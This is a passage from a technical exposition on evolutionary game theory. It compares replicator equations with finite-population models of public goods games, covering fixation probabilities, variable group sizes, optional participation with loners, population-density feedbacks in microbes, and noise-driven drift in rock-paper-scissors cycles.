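Increasing the population size tenfold has nearly the same effect as increasing the selection strength tenfold, because the outcome depends on the product $ws_MM$. Traulsen and Hauert's general rule is that chance determines the outcome when $wM$ is far below 1, and the replicator equation's prediction holds again when $wM$ is far above 1.

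Cooperation does so well at $w=0.01$ because selection this weak acts more slowly than chance. Under the equation for the Fermi rule, cooperators take about 1,000 units of time to fall from 50% to 12%, where one unit is long enough for each player to reconsider once on average. Chance alone makes a population of 100 uniform after about 140 units on average, so most runs end before selection has had much effect.

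Even when $wM$ is large, the replicator equation can be wrong about a strategy that only one or two players use. With a single defector among 99 cooperators at $w=1$, the equation predicts full defection, but the formula gives the defector only a 35% chance of taking over. In the other 65% of cases, the defector copies a cooperator before enough others have copied it, and cooperation survives. Ten defectors fail only 1.4% of the time. These chances hardly depend on population size, so ten defectors among a million players are about as likely to take over as ten among a hundred. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors has a chance of about $2\times10^{-19}$ at $w=1$. At $w=0.01$ its chance is 0.8%, close to the 1% it would have by luck alone.

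Mutation brings lost strategies back, so no state is final, and the question becomes how much time the population spends in each. Hauert and McAvoy give the answer for mutations that are much rarer than one in $M^2$ updates. The population is then almost always uniform, and the share of time it spends in full cooperation is $\rho_C/(\rho_C+\rho_D)$, where $\rho_C$ and $\rho_D$ are the fixation probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector. In the example this works out to

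$$\frac{1}{1+e^{ws_M(M-1)}},$$

or 40% of the time at $w=0.01$ and 1.5% at $w=0.1$. At $w=1$ the share is negligible.

### Games in which the starting share matters

Chance matters more when returns are not constant. In Hauert and McAvoy's game with groups of eight and a multiplier rising from 3 to 7, a lone cooperator's strategy would never spread close to the threshold of 62.5% under the replicator equation, but in a finite population it sometimes does.

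For weak selection in a large population, a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value $1/M$ if the threshold is below one third. Traulsen and Hauert explain this one-third rule, which was first found for two-player games. On its way from one copy to takeover or extinction, an invading type meets its own kind one third of the time on average, so it needs to be the better strategy when it makes up one third of the population. Hauert and McAvoy show that the rule also holds for groups whose multiplier changes linearly with the number of contributors. By the same reasoning, a lone defector's fixation probability exceeds $1/M$ if the threshold for cooperation is above two thirds.

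At 62.5%, then, selection opposes both kinds of invader in a very large population. In a smaller one, the sampling correction changes this. The exact condition for a lone defector to beat $1/M$ is

$$4r_N-r_1<\frac{3N(M-1)}{M-N},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_N$ are the multipliers for one contributor and for a full group. The left side is 25 here. The right side is 24 in the limit but 25.8 at $M=100$, and it falls to 25 at $M=176$. In any smaller population, defection is the better bet for an invader, and the replicator equation's 62.5% gives no hint of it.

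### Two orders of limits

The equation is the limit of the individual process, even though every finite population ends up uniform and some end up with the wrong strategy. Benaïm and Weibull (2003) prove results about both facts in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*. In their model, one randomly chosen player reconsiders every $1/M$ units of time, and the probabilities of switching vary continuously with the population shares.

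The first theorem fixes a time horizon $\mathcal T$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $X_M(t)$ be the share of cooperators in the finite population and $x(t)$ the solution of the differential equation from the same starting point. For two strategies and every sufficiently large $M$,

$$\Pr\left[\max_{0\le t\le \mathcal T}|X_M(t)-x(t)|\ge\varepsilon\right]\le 2e^{-\kappa\varepsilon^2M},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $M$. The maximum is taken over the whole interval, so the bound covers the entire path and not just its endpoint. It falls exponentially with population size. Because $\varepsilon$ enters as a square, halving the tolerance takes a population four times as large to keep the same bound. The sampling correction lies slightly outside their assumptions, since it makes the switching probabilities depend on $M$, but the extra term is of order $1/M$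 and fades in the same limit.

The theorem does not cover what happens after $\mathcal T$. To study that, one has to fix $M$ and let time run. Benaïm and Weibull show that a population becomes uniform with probability one, and stays so forever, if nobody switches to a strategy that no one uses and if a strategy used by some but not all players can always lose a user. Imitation without mutation meets both conditions. The equation therefore describes any bounded stretch of time correctly if the population is large enough, but when it predicts a lasting mixture, a population of any finite size eventually becomes uniform instead.

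Benaïm and Weibull also bound how long the agreement lasts. An attractor is a state or cycle to which the equation returns after small disturbances, and the finite population stays near one for a time that grows exponentially with $M$. Full defection in the basic game is an attractor that imitation cannot leave, so the equation remains accurate indefinitely once the population reaches it.

### How long a mixture lasts

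A public goods game with diminishing returns can have a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. For example, with groups of five, $c=1$, and a multiplier that falls linearly from 8 for a single contributor to 4 for a full group, the replicator equation has a stable equilibrium at 37.5% cooperators. Below that share, cooperators have a higher expected payoff than defectors, and above it, a lower one.

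In a population of $M$ players the mixture lasts until a run of bad luck carries the cooperators down to zero against the pull of selection. The size of the obstacle is the payoff advantage of cooperators summed over the way down,

$$B=\int_0^{x^*}(F_C-F_D)\,dx,$$

with $x^*$ the equilibrium share. Under the Fermi rule with expected payoffs, the time to fixation grows roughly like $e^{wMB}$. In this example $B=0.1125$, and at $w=1$ the average waiting time, starting from the mixture and including the sampling correction, comes to the following.

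| Population size $M$ | Average time until one strategy takes over |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 400 |
| 100 | over 50,000 |
| 200 | over 2 billion |

If every player reconsidered once a day, a mixture of 50 players would last about a year on average and one of 200 players would last millions of years. Traulsen and Hauert point out that these times vary widely, so a particular population may lose its mixture much earlier or later. In numerical results for groups of eight, Hauert and McAvoy found that mixtures also persist with mutation. When selection was strong and returns diminished steeply, fixation times became "astronomical" and the population stayed mixed even at mutation rates as low as $1/M^3$, although mutants that rare would normally leave it uniform nearly all the time.

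In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) let the returns to cooperation vary at random between groups. With probability $p$, each further contribution to a group adds $1+\delta$ times as much as the last, and otherwise it adds $1-\delta$ times as much. Their equation for a well-mixed population, derived from the Fermi rule, has five possible outcomes. With groups of five, $r=3$, $p=0.6$ and $\delta=0.2$, everyone defects. If $\delta$ rises to 0.4, cooperation spreads only when the share of cooperators starts above a threshold, about 67% by their formula. With $r=5.1$, the equation can predict full cooperation, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, or that either can result, depending on the initial share of cooperators. Monte Carlo simulations confirmed the equation's outcomes.

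The agreement is good evidence for the equation, but where cooperators and defectors coexist, it depends on the population being large. At $r=5.1$, $p=0.4$ and $\delta=0.1$, the equation settles at about 32% cooperators. $B$ is only 0.0029 there because the payoffs of the two strategies differ by at most 2% of the cost of a contribution. With $w=1$, the factor $e^{wMB}$ is 18 for 1,000 players and more than a trillion for 10,000. With 1,000 players, chance would soon end the coexistence that the equation predicts is permanent.

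A population of ten thousand can also behave differently from an infinite one. In *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, Eriksson and Lindgren studied a repeated group dilemma in which a player with trigger level $k$ cooperates as long as at least $k$ others do. For some payoffs, their deterministic equations, which include a small mutation rate, have a stable cycle in which defectors take over for a time, then lose ground to players who cooperate only if nearly everyone else does. When Eriksson and Lindgren let chance decide which of ten thousand players left offspring, the population left the cycle and spent most of its time near a fixed point. That fixed point is also stable in the deterministic equations, so the noise had moved the population from one attractor to another. Randomness in the mutations alone had a weaker effect.

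The way the simulation models selection may explain part of this. Fitness differences act on only a tenth of the population per generation, but the simulation draws the entire next generation at random. This slows selection to a tenth of its speed without weakening the random resampling, so 10,000 players behave more like 1,000.

### Must one choose between the two methods?

Greenwood and Ashlock (2021), in *A comparison of the Moran Process and replicator equations*, ran both methods on a public goods game with $r$ between 1 and $N$ and compared their predictions over time and at the end. They conclude that "only one of these methods should be used" in future research. They object to the Moran process, which models births and deaths. They grant that its popularity is understandable, since it is easy to explain and trivial to program, but they see fundamental problems in drawing conclusions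 from it. They also say their results suggest that either method could be used to study how strategies evolve, which makes it harder to defend dropping one.

The Moran process leads to the adjusted replicator equation as the population grows, so the two models are related. *A comparison of the Moran Process and replicator equations* rests part of its case on treating them as unrelated, describing the underlying mathematics as "completely different" because one is purely random and the other purely deterministic. Choosing between them for a given population means deciding whether the population size $M$ is large enough for the noise not to matter. The comparison may have been new for this game, but it was not the first of its kind. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2004) had already analysed the Moran process for games with two strategies and cited earlier simulations of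 finite populations playing the Hawk–Dove game, a contest over a resource.

Greenwood (2016) argued in *On the Use of Spatial Games in Explaining Human Cooperation* that Moran updating with weak selection makes it hard for players to switch strategies, which contributes to overestimates of cooperation compared with experiments on people. The fixation probabilities above show something similar in a well-mixed population, where cooperators win 45% of the time at $w=0.01$ and $M=100$. That figure comes from the Fermi rule, but the Moran process gives nearly the same one at such a low $w$, so the cause is weak selection in a small population rather than the update rule. A researcher who believes that people respond strongly to payoffs should raise $w$, and the excess cooperation will vanish. If people in a group of 100 do respond weakly, however, the replicator equation gets the outcome wrong.

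Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, argue for simulating every individual. They write that the replicator equation no longer predicts the outcome correctly when the population is finite. This is too strong for the basic public goods game, since at $w=1$ a population of 100 that starts evenly divided almost certainly ends in defection, as the equation predicts. But they also say that finite size alone is no reason to give up mathematics for simulation, because formulas for fixation probabilities exist and rare mutation leads to a tractable chain of jumps between uniform populations.

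Their argument depends on finite size combined with frequent mutation. When the mutation rate exceeds roughly $1/M^2$, several mutant strategies compete at once, and theory that assumes one invader at a time fails. They estimate that even bacteria, which have a very low mutation rate, are far above this threshold, as are typical simulations with 1,000 agents. If mutation also keeps producing strategies that were not specified in advance, there is no fixed set of strategies whose shares an equation can track.

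This argument does not apply to the public goods game with two strategies. Mutation can only turn a cooperator into a defector or the reverse, so the state of the population is still a single number between 0 and $M$. Hauert and McAvoy calculate the long-run probability of every state from a matrix with $M+1$ rows, at any mutation rate and without simulation. Simulation becomes worthwhile when players differ in more than their strategy or when new strategies keep appearing. Adami and colleagues themselves insist that mathematics is crucial for validating simulations. Greenwood (2017) used it this way in *A Fuzzy System Approach for Choosing Public Goods Game Strategies*, which gave simulated players graded if-then rules for deciding whether to contribute and took the qualitative match with the replicator equation as validation of the rules.

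*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* tests the claim more exactly, with a criterion for when the Moran process and the replicator equation agree about the long run. The two models are compatible if starting points that lead the equation to the same resting state have the same fixation probability in the limit of a large population, and starting points that lead to different resting states have different ones. In this limit, the selection strength $w$ falls as the population size $M$ increases, but slowly enough that $wM$ still grows without bound.

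The basic game passes by this criterion, since the equation goes to full defection from every mixed start and the fixation probability of cooperation goes to zero. Games with a threshold also pass. Two-player games with a stable mixture fail unless the mixture is exactly one half. With any other mixture, the population almost always ends up at the extreme nearer the mixture, so in the limit the fixation probability is 0 or 1, as if the equation had settled at that extreme. The game with the multiplier falling from 8 to 4 behaves the same way, because its payoff difference is also linear in $x$. Its mixture has 37.5% cooperators, which is closer to extinction than to takeover, so defectors nearly always win in the end. The mixture would be one half only if the multiplier for a full group exactly equalled the group size.

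This verdict concerns the final state, which a population of 200 takes over two billion units of time to reach. Benaïm and Weibull's theorem concerns the path until then, so the equation is still the right tool for predicting what a large population will look like after a thousand rounds of imitation. The Moran process or another finite model is the right tool for small populations, for the odds of a rare strategy, and for predicting which strategy is left at the end.

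Even a finite model may not settle that last question. Molina and Earn (2021) studied the $n$-player snowdrift game, a common model of cooperation. They found conditions under which the trait that takes over depends on the selection process (the rule by which individuals replace one another), no matter how large the population is. Any such rule only approximates what real populations do, so a result that holds only under the Moran process is weak evidence about them.

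## Group sizes that vary

The equations so far give every group exactly $N$ members, but group sizes in nature vary a good deal. Peña, in *Group-Size Diversity in Public Goods Games*, collects reports of heavily skewed group sizes among tuna, buffaloes, lions, killer whales and humans. Brännström, Gross and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*, suggest two general reasons for this variation. Individuals that move about interact with whoever is near, and spores or seeds land on patches of different sizes.

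Group size matters because it sets the net cost of contributing, which is $c(1-r/S)$ in a group that actually has $S$ members. If cooperators and defectors are equally likely to end up in a group of any particular size, the contributions of their co-players cancel on average, and

$$F_C-F_D=-c\left(1-r\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac1S\right]\right),$$

where $\mathrm{E}[1/S]$ is the average of $1/S$ over the groups a player could land in. The replicator equation keeps its form, with $\mathrm{E}[1/S]$ in place of $1/N$. Cooperators spread if $r$ exceeds $1/\mathrm{E}[1/S]$, which is generally smaller than the average of $S$.

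### Which average counts

Suppose half of the players are in pairs and half are in groups of eight. The average of $1/S$ is $\frac12\left(\frac12+\frac18\right)=\frac5{16}$, so cooperators spread once $r$ exceeds 3.2. Players' average group size is five, but if every group had five members, $r$ would have to exceed 5. At $r=4$ and $c=1$, a contribution returns 2 to the contributor in a pair, for a net gain of 1, and 0.5 in a group of eight, for a net loss of 0.5. The average net gain is therefore 0.25.

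Suppose instead that half of the groups are pairs and half have eight players. A hundred groups of each size contain 200 and 800 players respectively, so only one player in five is in a pair. The average of $1/S$ over players is then $0.2\times\frac12+0.8\times\frac18=0.2$, and cooperators need $r>5$.

Brännström and colleagues give a formula for the conversion. If a fraction $p_n$ of the groups have $n$ members and the mean group size is $\mu$, a player lands in a group of size $n$ with probability $np_n/\mu$. Averaging $1/n$ with these probabilities cancels the $n$ and leaves $\mathrm{E}[1/S]=1/\mu$. As Peña points out, the linear game therefore depends on the distribution of group sizes only through its mean, taken over groups. In the population with half its players in pairs, 80% of the groups are pairs and the mean group size is 3.2, so $\mathrm{E}[1/S]=1/3.2$.

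When players move quickly between groups of different sizes, their average payoff should weight each size by the share of players in groups of that size. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, instead weight each size by its share of groups. They study a snowdrift game, in which everyone in a group gets a benefit $b$ if at least one member cooperates, and the cooperators share the cost $c$ of the task. Their players join and leave groups so quickly that they sample every group size before anyone reconsiders a strategy. Such players spend more time in large groups than the share of groups suggests, because large groups hold more players. The main finding, that free-riders can disappear, still holds with weights by players, but under a stricter condition. Suppose half the groups are pairs and half are single players. With weights by groups,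 free-riders disappear if $c$ is below two thirds of $b$. With weights by players, $c$ must be below half of $b$.

A model with varying groups must therefore say whether its distribution counts groups or players. It also has to settle three other matters:

- **Players without partners.** A lone contributor who may still use the pool gets back $rc$, a profit whenever $r>1$. A lone player who cannot play at all gains nothing from being a cooperator.
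- **The multiplier.** The return $r/S$ shrinks with size because members divide a fixed pool. If the good is something like a warning call, which each member can use in full, the contributor's own return need not depend on $S$.
- **What determines the size.** If players choose it, cooperators and defectors may face different distributions, and the formula above fails. *Population dynamics and games of variable size* (2024) examines such a case, in which one player decides how many others will take part. A change in that player's strategy can turn one type of game into another without any change in the payoffs.

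### Mixing sizes when returns are not constant

With constant returns, a fixed mixture of group sizes only moves the threshold. Let the first contribution to a pool be worth $rc$ in total and each further one $\eta$ times as much as the last, so that $\eta<1$ means diminishing returns and $\eta>1$ increasing returns. Peña's analysis of this game gives

$$F_C-F_D=c\left(r\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{(1-x+\eta x)^{S-1}}{S}\right]-1\right).$$

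For a given mean group size, more variation then always favours cooperation. With $r=9$ and $\eta=0.8$, the population settles at 68% cooperators if all groups have five members, and at 84% if half the groups are pairs and half have eight members. Under diminishing returns, a contribution is worth very little in a large group full of contributors, but the stronger incentive to contribute in pairs more than makes up for the weaker incentive in groups of eight.

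Variation in group size does not always help cooperators. For other payoffs, Peña and Nöldeke (2016) found that whether it helps or hurts depends on the curvature of the gain from cooperating. Károlyi and Scheuring, in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, simulated a threshold game with 2,000 players, where everyone in a group receives the benefit only if at least $k$ members cooperate. Group sizes varied at random around 12. More variation raised the share of cooperators until the smallest groups had fewer than $k$ members, and lowered it after that. Groups that small can never reach the threshold, so their cooperators always waste their contributions.

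Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, found that mixing group sizes can produce an outcome that neither size produces alone, but only if returns diminish in one size and increase in the other. In their model, a fraction $\theta$ of each player's games have three players and the rest have two. Because $\theta$ is a fraction of a player's games rather than of all groups, $\mathrm{E}[1/S]=(1-\theta)/2+\theta/3$. With constant returns, the threshold is therefore $r=6/(3-\theta)$, which rises from 2 to 3 as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1.

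For example, suppose a quarter of the games have three players and the rest have two, with $\eta=0.5$ in pairs and $\eta=1.8$ in threes. According to Llabrés and colleagues' equation, at $r=2.22$ a population that starts with fewer than 84% cooperators settles at a mixture with 18%. If it starts above 84%, it goes to full cooperation. The pairs help cooperators when cooperators are rare and the threes help them when they are common, but in between neither effect is strong enough to stop them from declining. With only one group size, this game can have a stable mixture or a threshold, but never both. Here both exist only for $r$ between about 2.19 and 2.25, and the payoff differences are below 2% of the cost of contributing. Llabrés and colleagues' simulations of well-mixed populations of 12,000 players agree with their equation, but in a population of 1,000, chance would soon destroy such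 a weakly stable mixture.

Other simulations used 2,400 players on fixed networks of groups of two and three. When every player played the same number of games, the results stayed close to the equation's predictions. When a few players played very many games, cooperation spread at lower values of $r$, especially if the first cooperators were among these well-connected players. Strategies cluster around them, so the mean-field approximation fails.

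### Players who may stay out

In these models, the distribution of group sizes stays the same as the mix of strategies changes. If players can refuse to join, the distribution changes with the mix. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) adds a third strategy, loners, who refuse to join and receive a small fixed payoff $\sigma$. The paper assumes $0<\sigma<(r-1)c$, so a loner earns more than a member of a group of defectors but less than a member of a group of cooperators.

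From time to time, $N$ randomly chosen players receive an invitation. Loners, a share $z$ of the population, decline. The $S$ players who accept play a public goods game. If only one player accepts, no game takes place and that player also gets $\sigma$. Players choose their strategies beforehand and cannot react to who else accepts.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, derive the expected payoffs. Consider a player who accepts. Each of the other $N-1$ invited players accepts with probability $1-z$, so the average of $1/S$ is

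$$A(z)=\sum_{S=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{S-1}(1-z)^{S-1}z^{N-S}\,\frac1S=\frac{1-z^N}{N(1-z)}.$$

The sum simplifies because $\frac1S\binom{N-1}{S-1}=\frac1N\binom{N}{S}$, which turns it into a binomial sum without its first term. Let $f=x/(x+y)$ be the share of cooperators among the players willing to join. In a group of $S$, a defector has $(S-1)f$ cooperating co-players on average and earns $rcf(1-1/S)$. With probability $z^{N-1}$ nobody else accepts and the player gets $\sigma$. The three payoffs are therefore

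$$F_L=\sigma,\qquad F_D=\sigma z^{N-1}+rcf\,\bigl(1-A(z)\bigr),\qquad F_C=F_D-c\,L(z),$$

$$L(z)=1+(r-1)z^{N-1}-rA(z).$$

The function $L(z)$ is the net cost of contributing, in units of $c$, averaged over all group sizes from two upwards. The middle term excludes the case of a lone player, who contributes nothing. Without loners, $L(0)=1-r/N$, as in the game with fixed groups. When nearly everyone is a loner, almost all games are between pairs, and a contributor in a pair gets back $r/2$ of each unit contributed. Cooperating then gives a higher payoff than defecting if $r>2$.

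Hauert and colleagues prove that for $r$ between 2 and $N$, $L$ changes sign exactly once, at a share of loners $\hat z$. Defectors earn more than cooperators below $\hat z$ and less above it. For $N=5$ and $r=3$, $\hat z$ is 46%. At that share, participants in the games that take place are in groups of 3.26 on average, which is more than $r$. Cooperators still earn as much as defectors, because the average of $1/S$ over these participants is exactly one third, or $1/r$.

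The cooperators' lead above $\hat z$ is another case of Simpson's paradox, since defectors still do better within every mixed group.

### Closed orbits

The replicator equation for the three strategies becomes simple when written for $f$ and $z$:

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-f(1-f)\,c\,L(z),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=z(1-z)\,(1-z^{N-1})\,\bigl[\sigma-(r-1)cf\bigr].$$

The square bracket compares a loner's payoff with a participant's. In a group where everyone contributes, each member earns $(r-1)c$, so participants who find a partner earn $(r-1)cf$ on average. Loners become more common when this average is less than their own payoff, $\sigma$.

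If $r>2$, both right-hand sides are zero at an interior point with $z=\hat z$ and $f=\sigma/((r-1)c)$. The strategy frequencies cycle around this point. When there are many loners, groups are small and cooperators gain on defectors. Once most participants cooperate, joining yields a higher payoff than staying out, so loners decline. Groups then grow, and defectors gain on cooperators. When too few participants contribute, players drop out again and groups shrink.

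The cycle never winds down or up, and a conserved quantity shows why. Dividing one equation by the other separates $f$ from $z$, and integrating gives

$$H=\sigma\ln f+\bigl((r-1)c-\sigma\bigr)\ln(1-f)+\int\frac{c\,L(z)}{z(1-z)(1-z^{N-1})}\,dz,$$

which stays constant along every solution. $H$ has a single maximum, at the interior point, and falls to minus infinity towards the edges. Its level curves are therefore closed loops, and a population that starts on a loop stays on it forever. For $N=5$, $r=3$, $c=1$ and $\sigma=1$, small loops take about 18 units of time.

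The table shows the interior point for other multipliers, with $N=5$ and $c=\sigma=1$.

| Multiplier $r$ | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| 3.5 | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% |

A more productive pool (higher $r$) draws more players into the game, but nearly all of the additional participants are defectors. The share of cooperators among participants, $\sigma/((r-1)c)$, falls as $r$ rises. Hauert and colleagues conclude that raising the loner's payoff or inviting fewer players promotes cooperation better than raising $r$. They also show that each strategy earns exactly $\sigma$ on average over a full cycle, so although the public good recurs, players end up no better off than if everyone had been a loner.

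If $r$ is 2 or less, $L(z)$ is positive for every $z$ below 1 and there is no interior point. When a few cooperators appear in a population of loners, they at first earn more than $\sigma$ when they meet, and participation rises. But even in pairs a player earns more by defecting, so the share of cooperators among participants only falls. Soon participants earn less than $\sigma$, and the population returns to loners. Cooperation appears in brief bursts, and each requires a random shock to start.

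The mechanism depends on contributors getting back a share of their own contribution. In the others-only game they get none of it back, so a cooperator who finds a partner always earns $c$ less than by defecting, however small the group. The equation for $f$ becomes $df/dt=-f(1-f)c(1-z^{N-1})$. Cooperators therefore never gain on defectors, whatever the share of loners, and the population ends up with loners only.

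Hauert and colleagues call the dynamics highly degenerate, meaning that slight changes in the model would destroy the closed loops. If players instead switch to whatever strategy is currently best, the population approaches the interior point in damped oscillations. In a finite population, chance moves the state from one loop to another. The rotation from cooperators to defectors to loners and back is more robust. According to EvoLudo's online tutorial *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, Semmann and colleagues confirmed the oscillations in an experiment in 2003.

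### Populations that grow and shrink

Groups can also shrink without anyone refusing to join, because there are too few individuals around. The replicator equation describes only shares, so it cannot represent this. Hauert (2006), in *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, sets out a model that he published with Miranda Holmes and Michael Doebeli in the same year. Here $x$ and $y$ are the densities of cooperators and defectors, and $z=1-x-y$ is empty space. Individuals die at a rate $d$ and reproduce at a rate $\beta$ plus their payoff, but only if their offspring find an empty place:

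$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x\,\bigl[z(\beta+F_C)-d\bigr],\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=y\,\bigl[z(\beta+F_D)-d\bigr].$$

If one adjusts the death rate continuously so that the density $x+y$ stays constant, the model reduces to the ordinary replicator equation.

A group forms from $N$ randomly chosen places, of which only $S$ have an occupant. Empty places thus reduce the group in the same way as loners do, and the payoff difference is again $F_C-F_D=-cL(z)$. With $f$ for the share of cooperators among the living and $n=1-z$ for the density, the equations become

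$$\frac{df}{dt}=-f(1-f)\,z\,c\,L(z),\qquad \frac{dn}{dt}=n\,\Bigl[z\bigl(\beta+(r-1)cf(1-z^{N-1})\bigr)-d\Bigr].$$

When defectors spread, payoffs and population density fall. Groups shrink, and once the empty share exceeds $\hat z$, cooperators increase relative to defectors. This raises the density again, which enlarges the groups and restores the dilemma. Unlike in the optional game, the whole population can die out before the recovery begins.

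For $N=5$, $c=1$, $\beta=1$ and $d=1.2$, the birth rate without a public good is below the death rate. The outcome depends on $r$ as follows.

| Multiplier $r$ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| below about 2.09 | extinction |
| about 2.09 to 2.23 | an unstable mixture exists, but the population dies out, except for cycles very close to 2.23 |
| about 2.23 to 3.33 | stable mixture of cooperators and defectors |
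| above about 3.33 | cooperators only |

At $r=3$ the mixture fills 54% of the places, and 84% of the individuals are cooperators. Above $r=3.33$ defectors vanish, although $r$ is well below 5, because even a population of only cooperators leaves enough places empty to keep the groups small. In every row, a population that starts too sparse or with too many defectors still dies out.

The mixture is unstable at low $r$ because the population is sparse there. Additional individuals in a sparse population mostly give others someone to play with, whereas in a dense one they mostly take up space. A small loss of density in a sparse population therefore lowers payoffs and leads to further losses. Between the unstable and stable ranges of $r$, the model can produce lasting cycles, and for larger groups several cycles at once. Hauert notes that these cycles occur only in a tiny range of $r$ and may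 have little biological relevance.

The feedback requires groups of more than two. In a pairwise game, $S$ is 2 whenever a game takes place, so $r/S$ is fixed at $r/2$. If $r/2$ is above 1, the population loses its defectors, and if it is below 1, the population dies out. A change in density cannot switch the population from one regime to the other.

### Collapse and recovery in microbes

Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, simulated the feedback with individual agents that represent bacteria. Each round has four steps:

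1. The simulation divides all places, occupied or empty, at random into groups of $N$.
2. The individuals in each group play one public goods game.
3. Each individual duplicates with a probability equal to its payoff divided by the highest possible payoff, as long as there is room. The offspring of a cooperator is occasionally a cheater.
4. Each individual dies with a fixed probability.

Cheaters spread and the population collapses. The survivors are so few that many groups contain only cooperators or only cheaters. The groups of cooperators grow and refill the population until cheaters invade again. Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues attribute the recovery to this variation between groups. This is the effect of small $S$ described differently, because in a smaller group a cooperator's own contribution makes up more of the pool.

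Their model gives a lone cooperator a higher payoff than Hauert's does, because the cooperator keeps its whole multiplied contribution and earns $(r-1)c$. Cooperators therefore have the advantage in a sufficiently sparse population for every $r>1$, rather than only for $r>2$. With $N=5$ and $r=1.8$, they have the advantage when more than 70% of the places are empty, whereas under Hauert's assumption they never do.

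They then tested the mechanism with engineered *Escherichia coli*. The cooperating strain produced a signalling molecule that allowed cells to tolerate the antibiotic gentamicin, and the cheating strain used the molecule without making it. They spread a mixture of the two strains over many small wells, let it grow, added the antibiotic and pooled the survivors. In populations with 20% cooperators, a stronger dose caused a deeper collapse. So few cells survived the strong dose that they often formed groups of only one type when spread over new wells. Wells with only cooperators recovered much more often than wells with only cheaters, so cooperators typically increased in the pooled population.

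The experiment supports the link from collapse to recovery but does not show a lasting cycle. It covered only two rounds, and the evidence for the second round came mainly from separate tests of pure wells, which Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues combined with the measured frequencies of the different groups. Some cheaters also survived through resistance mutations, although this mattered less when the collapse was severe.

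### When the environment sets the density

Low density does not always favour cooperators. Károlyi and Scheuring combined their threshold game with a density that depends only on the death rate, so defectors can no longer cause a collapse. If a fraction $d$ of the places is empty, cooperators can fill at most a fraction $1-d$. An empty place makes the threshold as hard to reach as a defector does, since neither contributes.

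Suppose that each group has six places, three cooperators are enough to produce the benefit, and contributing costs 0.2 of the benefit. The equation then has a stable state in which cooperators occupy 63% of all places, provided that at least that many are occupied. If 80% of places are occupied, cooperators make up 79% of the population. If deaths reduce the occupied places to 63%, everyone cooperates. Cooperators persist as the population shrinks further, until they occupy less than about 20% of places. Groups then contain three cooperators too rarely for the benefit to outweigh the cost of contributing, and cooperators disappear abruptly.

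In simulations with 5,000 places, the share of cooperators followed the equation closely, including the sudden loss. Károlyi and Scheuring suggest testing the prediction in laboratory microbes. If it holds, a rise in production of a shared substance could be an early warning that production is about to stop.

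## Cooperators, defectors and loners in finite populations

In the optional game with $r$ between 2 and $N$, the frequencies of cooperators, defectors and loners cycle forever along closed orbits under the replicator equation. In a finite population, chance shifts the frequencies from orbit to orbit, on average outwards, until one strategy dies out. Without mutation, the cycle then ends and one of the two remaining strategies takes over.

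### Why chance widens the cycle

Unlike a population near a stable mixture, a population on a closed orbit does not drift back after a disturbance. If chance pushes it outwards, it follows the wider orbit until the next push. Inward and outward pushes also do not cancel, because a population that moves around a closed curve in steps of $1/M$ ends each step slightly outside the curve, just as a small straight step along a circle ends slightly outside the circle.

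Rock-paper-scissors shows the size of the effect. In each pairwise game, the winner gets 1, the loser gets $-s$, and a tie gives both players 0. When $s=1$, the game is zero-sum and the replicator equation has closed orbits around the even mixture of the three strategies. The product of the strategies' shares, $Q=p_1p_2p_3$, is constant along each orbit. $Q$ is $1/27$ at the even mixture and zero wherever a strategy is missing.

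Now let one player in a population of $M$ switch from the second strategy to the first. The product becomes

$$\left(p_1+\tfrac1M\right)\left(p_2-\tfrac1M\right)p_3=Q+\frac{(p_2-p_1)\,p_3}{M}-\frac{p_3}{M^2}.$$

The middle term averages to zero over all possible switches because the replicator equation conserves $Q$. The last term is negative whichever way the player switches. Under the coin-flipping rule, a step produces a switch between strategies 1 and 2 with probability $p_1p_2$, so switches between them lower $Q$ by $Q/M^2$ per step on average. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the total expected loss per step is $3Q/M^2$. Over one unit of time ($M$ steps), $Q$ falls on average by 1.5% in a population of 200 and by 0.06% in a population of 5,000.

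Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, averaged this drift over all compositions of the population. The average of $Q$ is $1/60$, so the average outward drift is $1/(20M^2)$ per step, independent of the selection strength.

The optional game's conserved quantity $H$ peaks at the interior point, as $Q$ does. For $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=\sigma=1$, $H$ is a concave function of the share of cooperators among participants, $f$, and the share of loners, $z$, so noise lowers $H$ on average at any population state.

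There is no exact formula for how long the three-strategy cycle lasts, as there is for fixation with two strategies. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated it under three rules for copying or reproducing, with 1,000 runs for each setting. In the zero-sum game, the first strategy disappeared after about $0.54M^2$ steps on average under all three rules and at every selection strength they tried, so the payoffs that drive the cycle did not prolong it. This average is 108 units of time for 200 players and 2,700 units for 5,000.

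### When payoffs pull the population back

If losing costs less than winning earns ($s<1$), the replicator equation spirals into the even mixture, and selection works against the noise. Under pairwise copying, the expected change in $Q$ per unit of time is close to

$$Q\left[w(1-s)(1-3q)-\frac3M\right],\qquad q=p_1p_2+p_2p_3+p_3p_1.$$

The factor $1-3q$ is 0 at the even mixture and 1 where everyone plays the same strategy, so noise dominates near the mixture and selection can dominate only farther from it.

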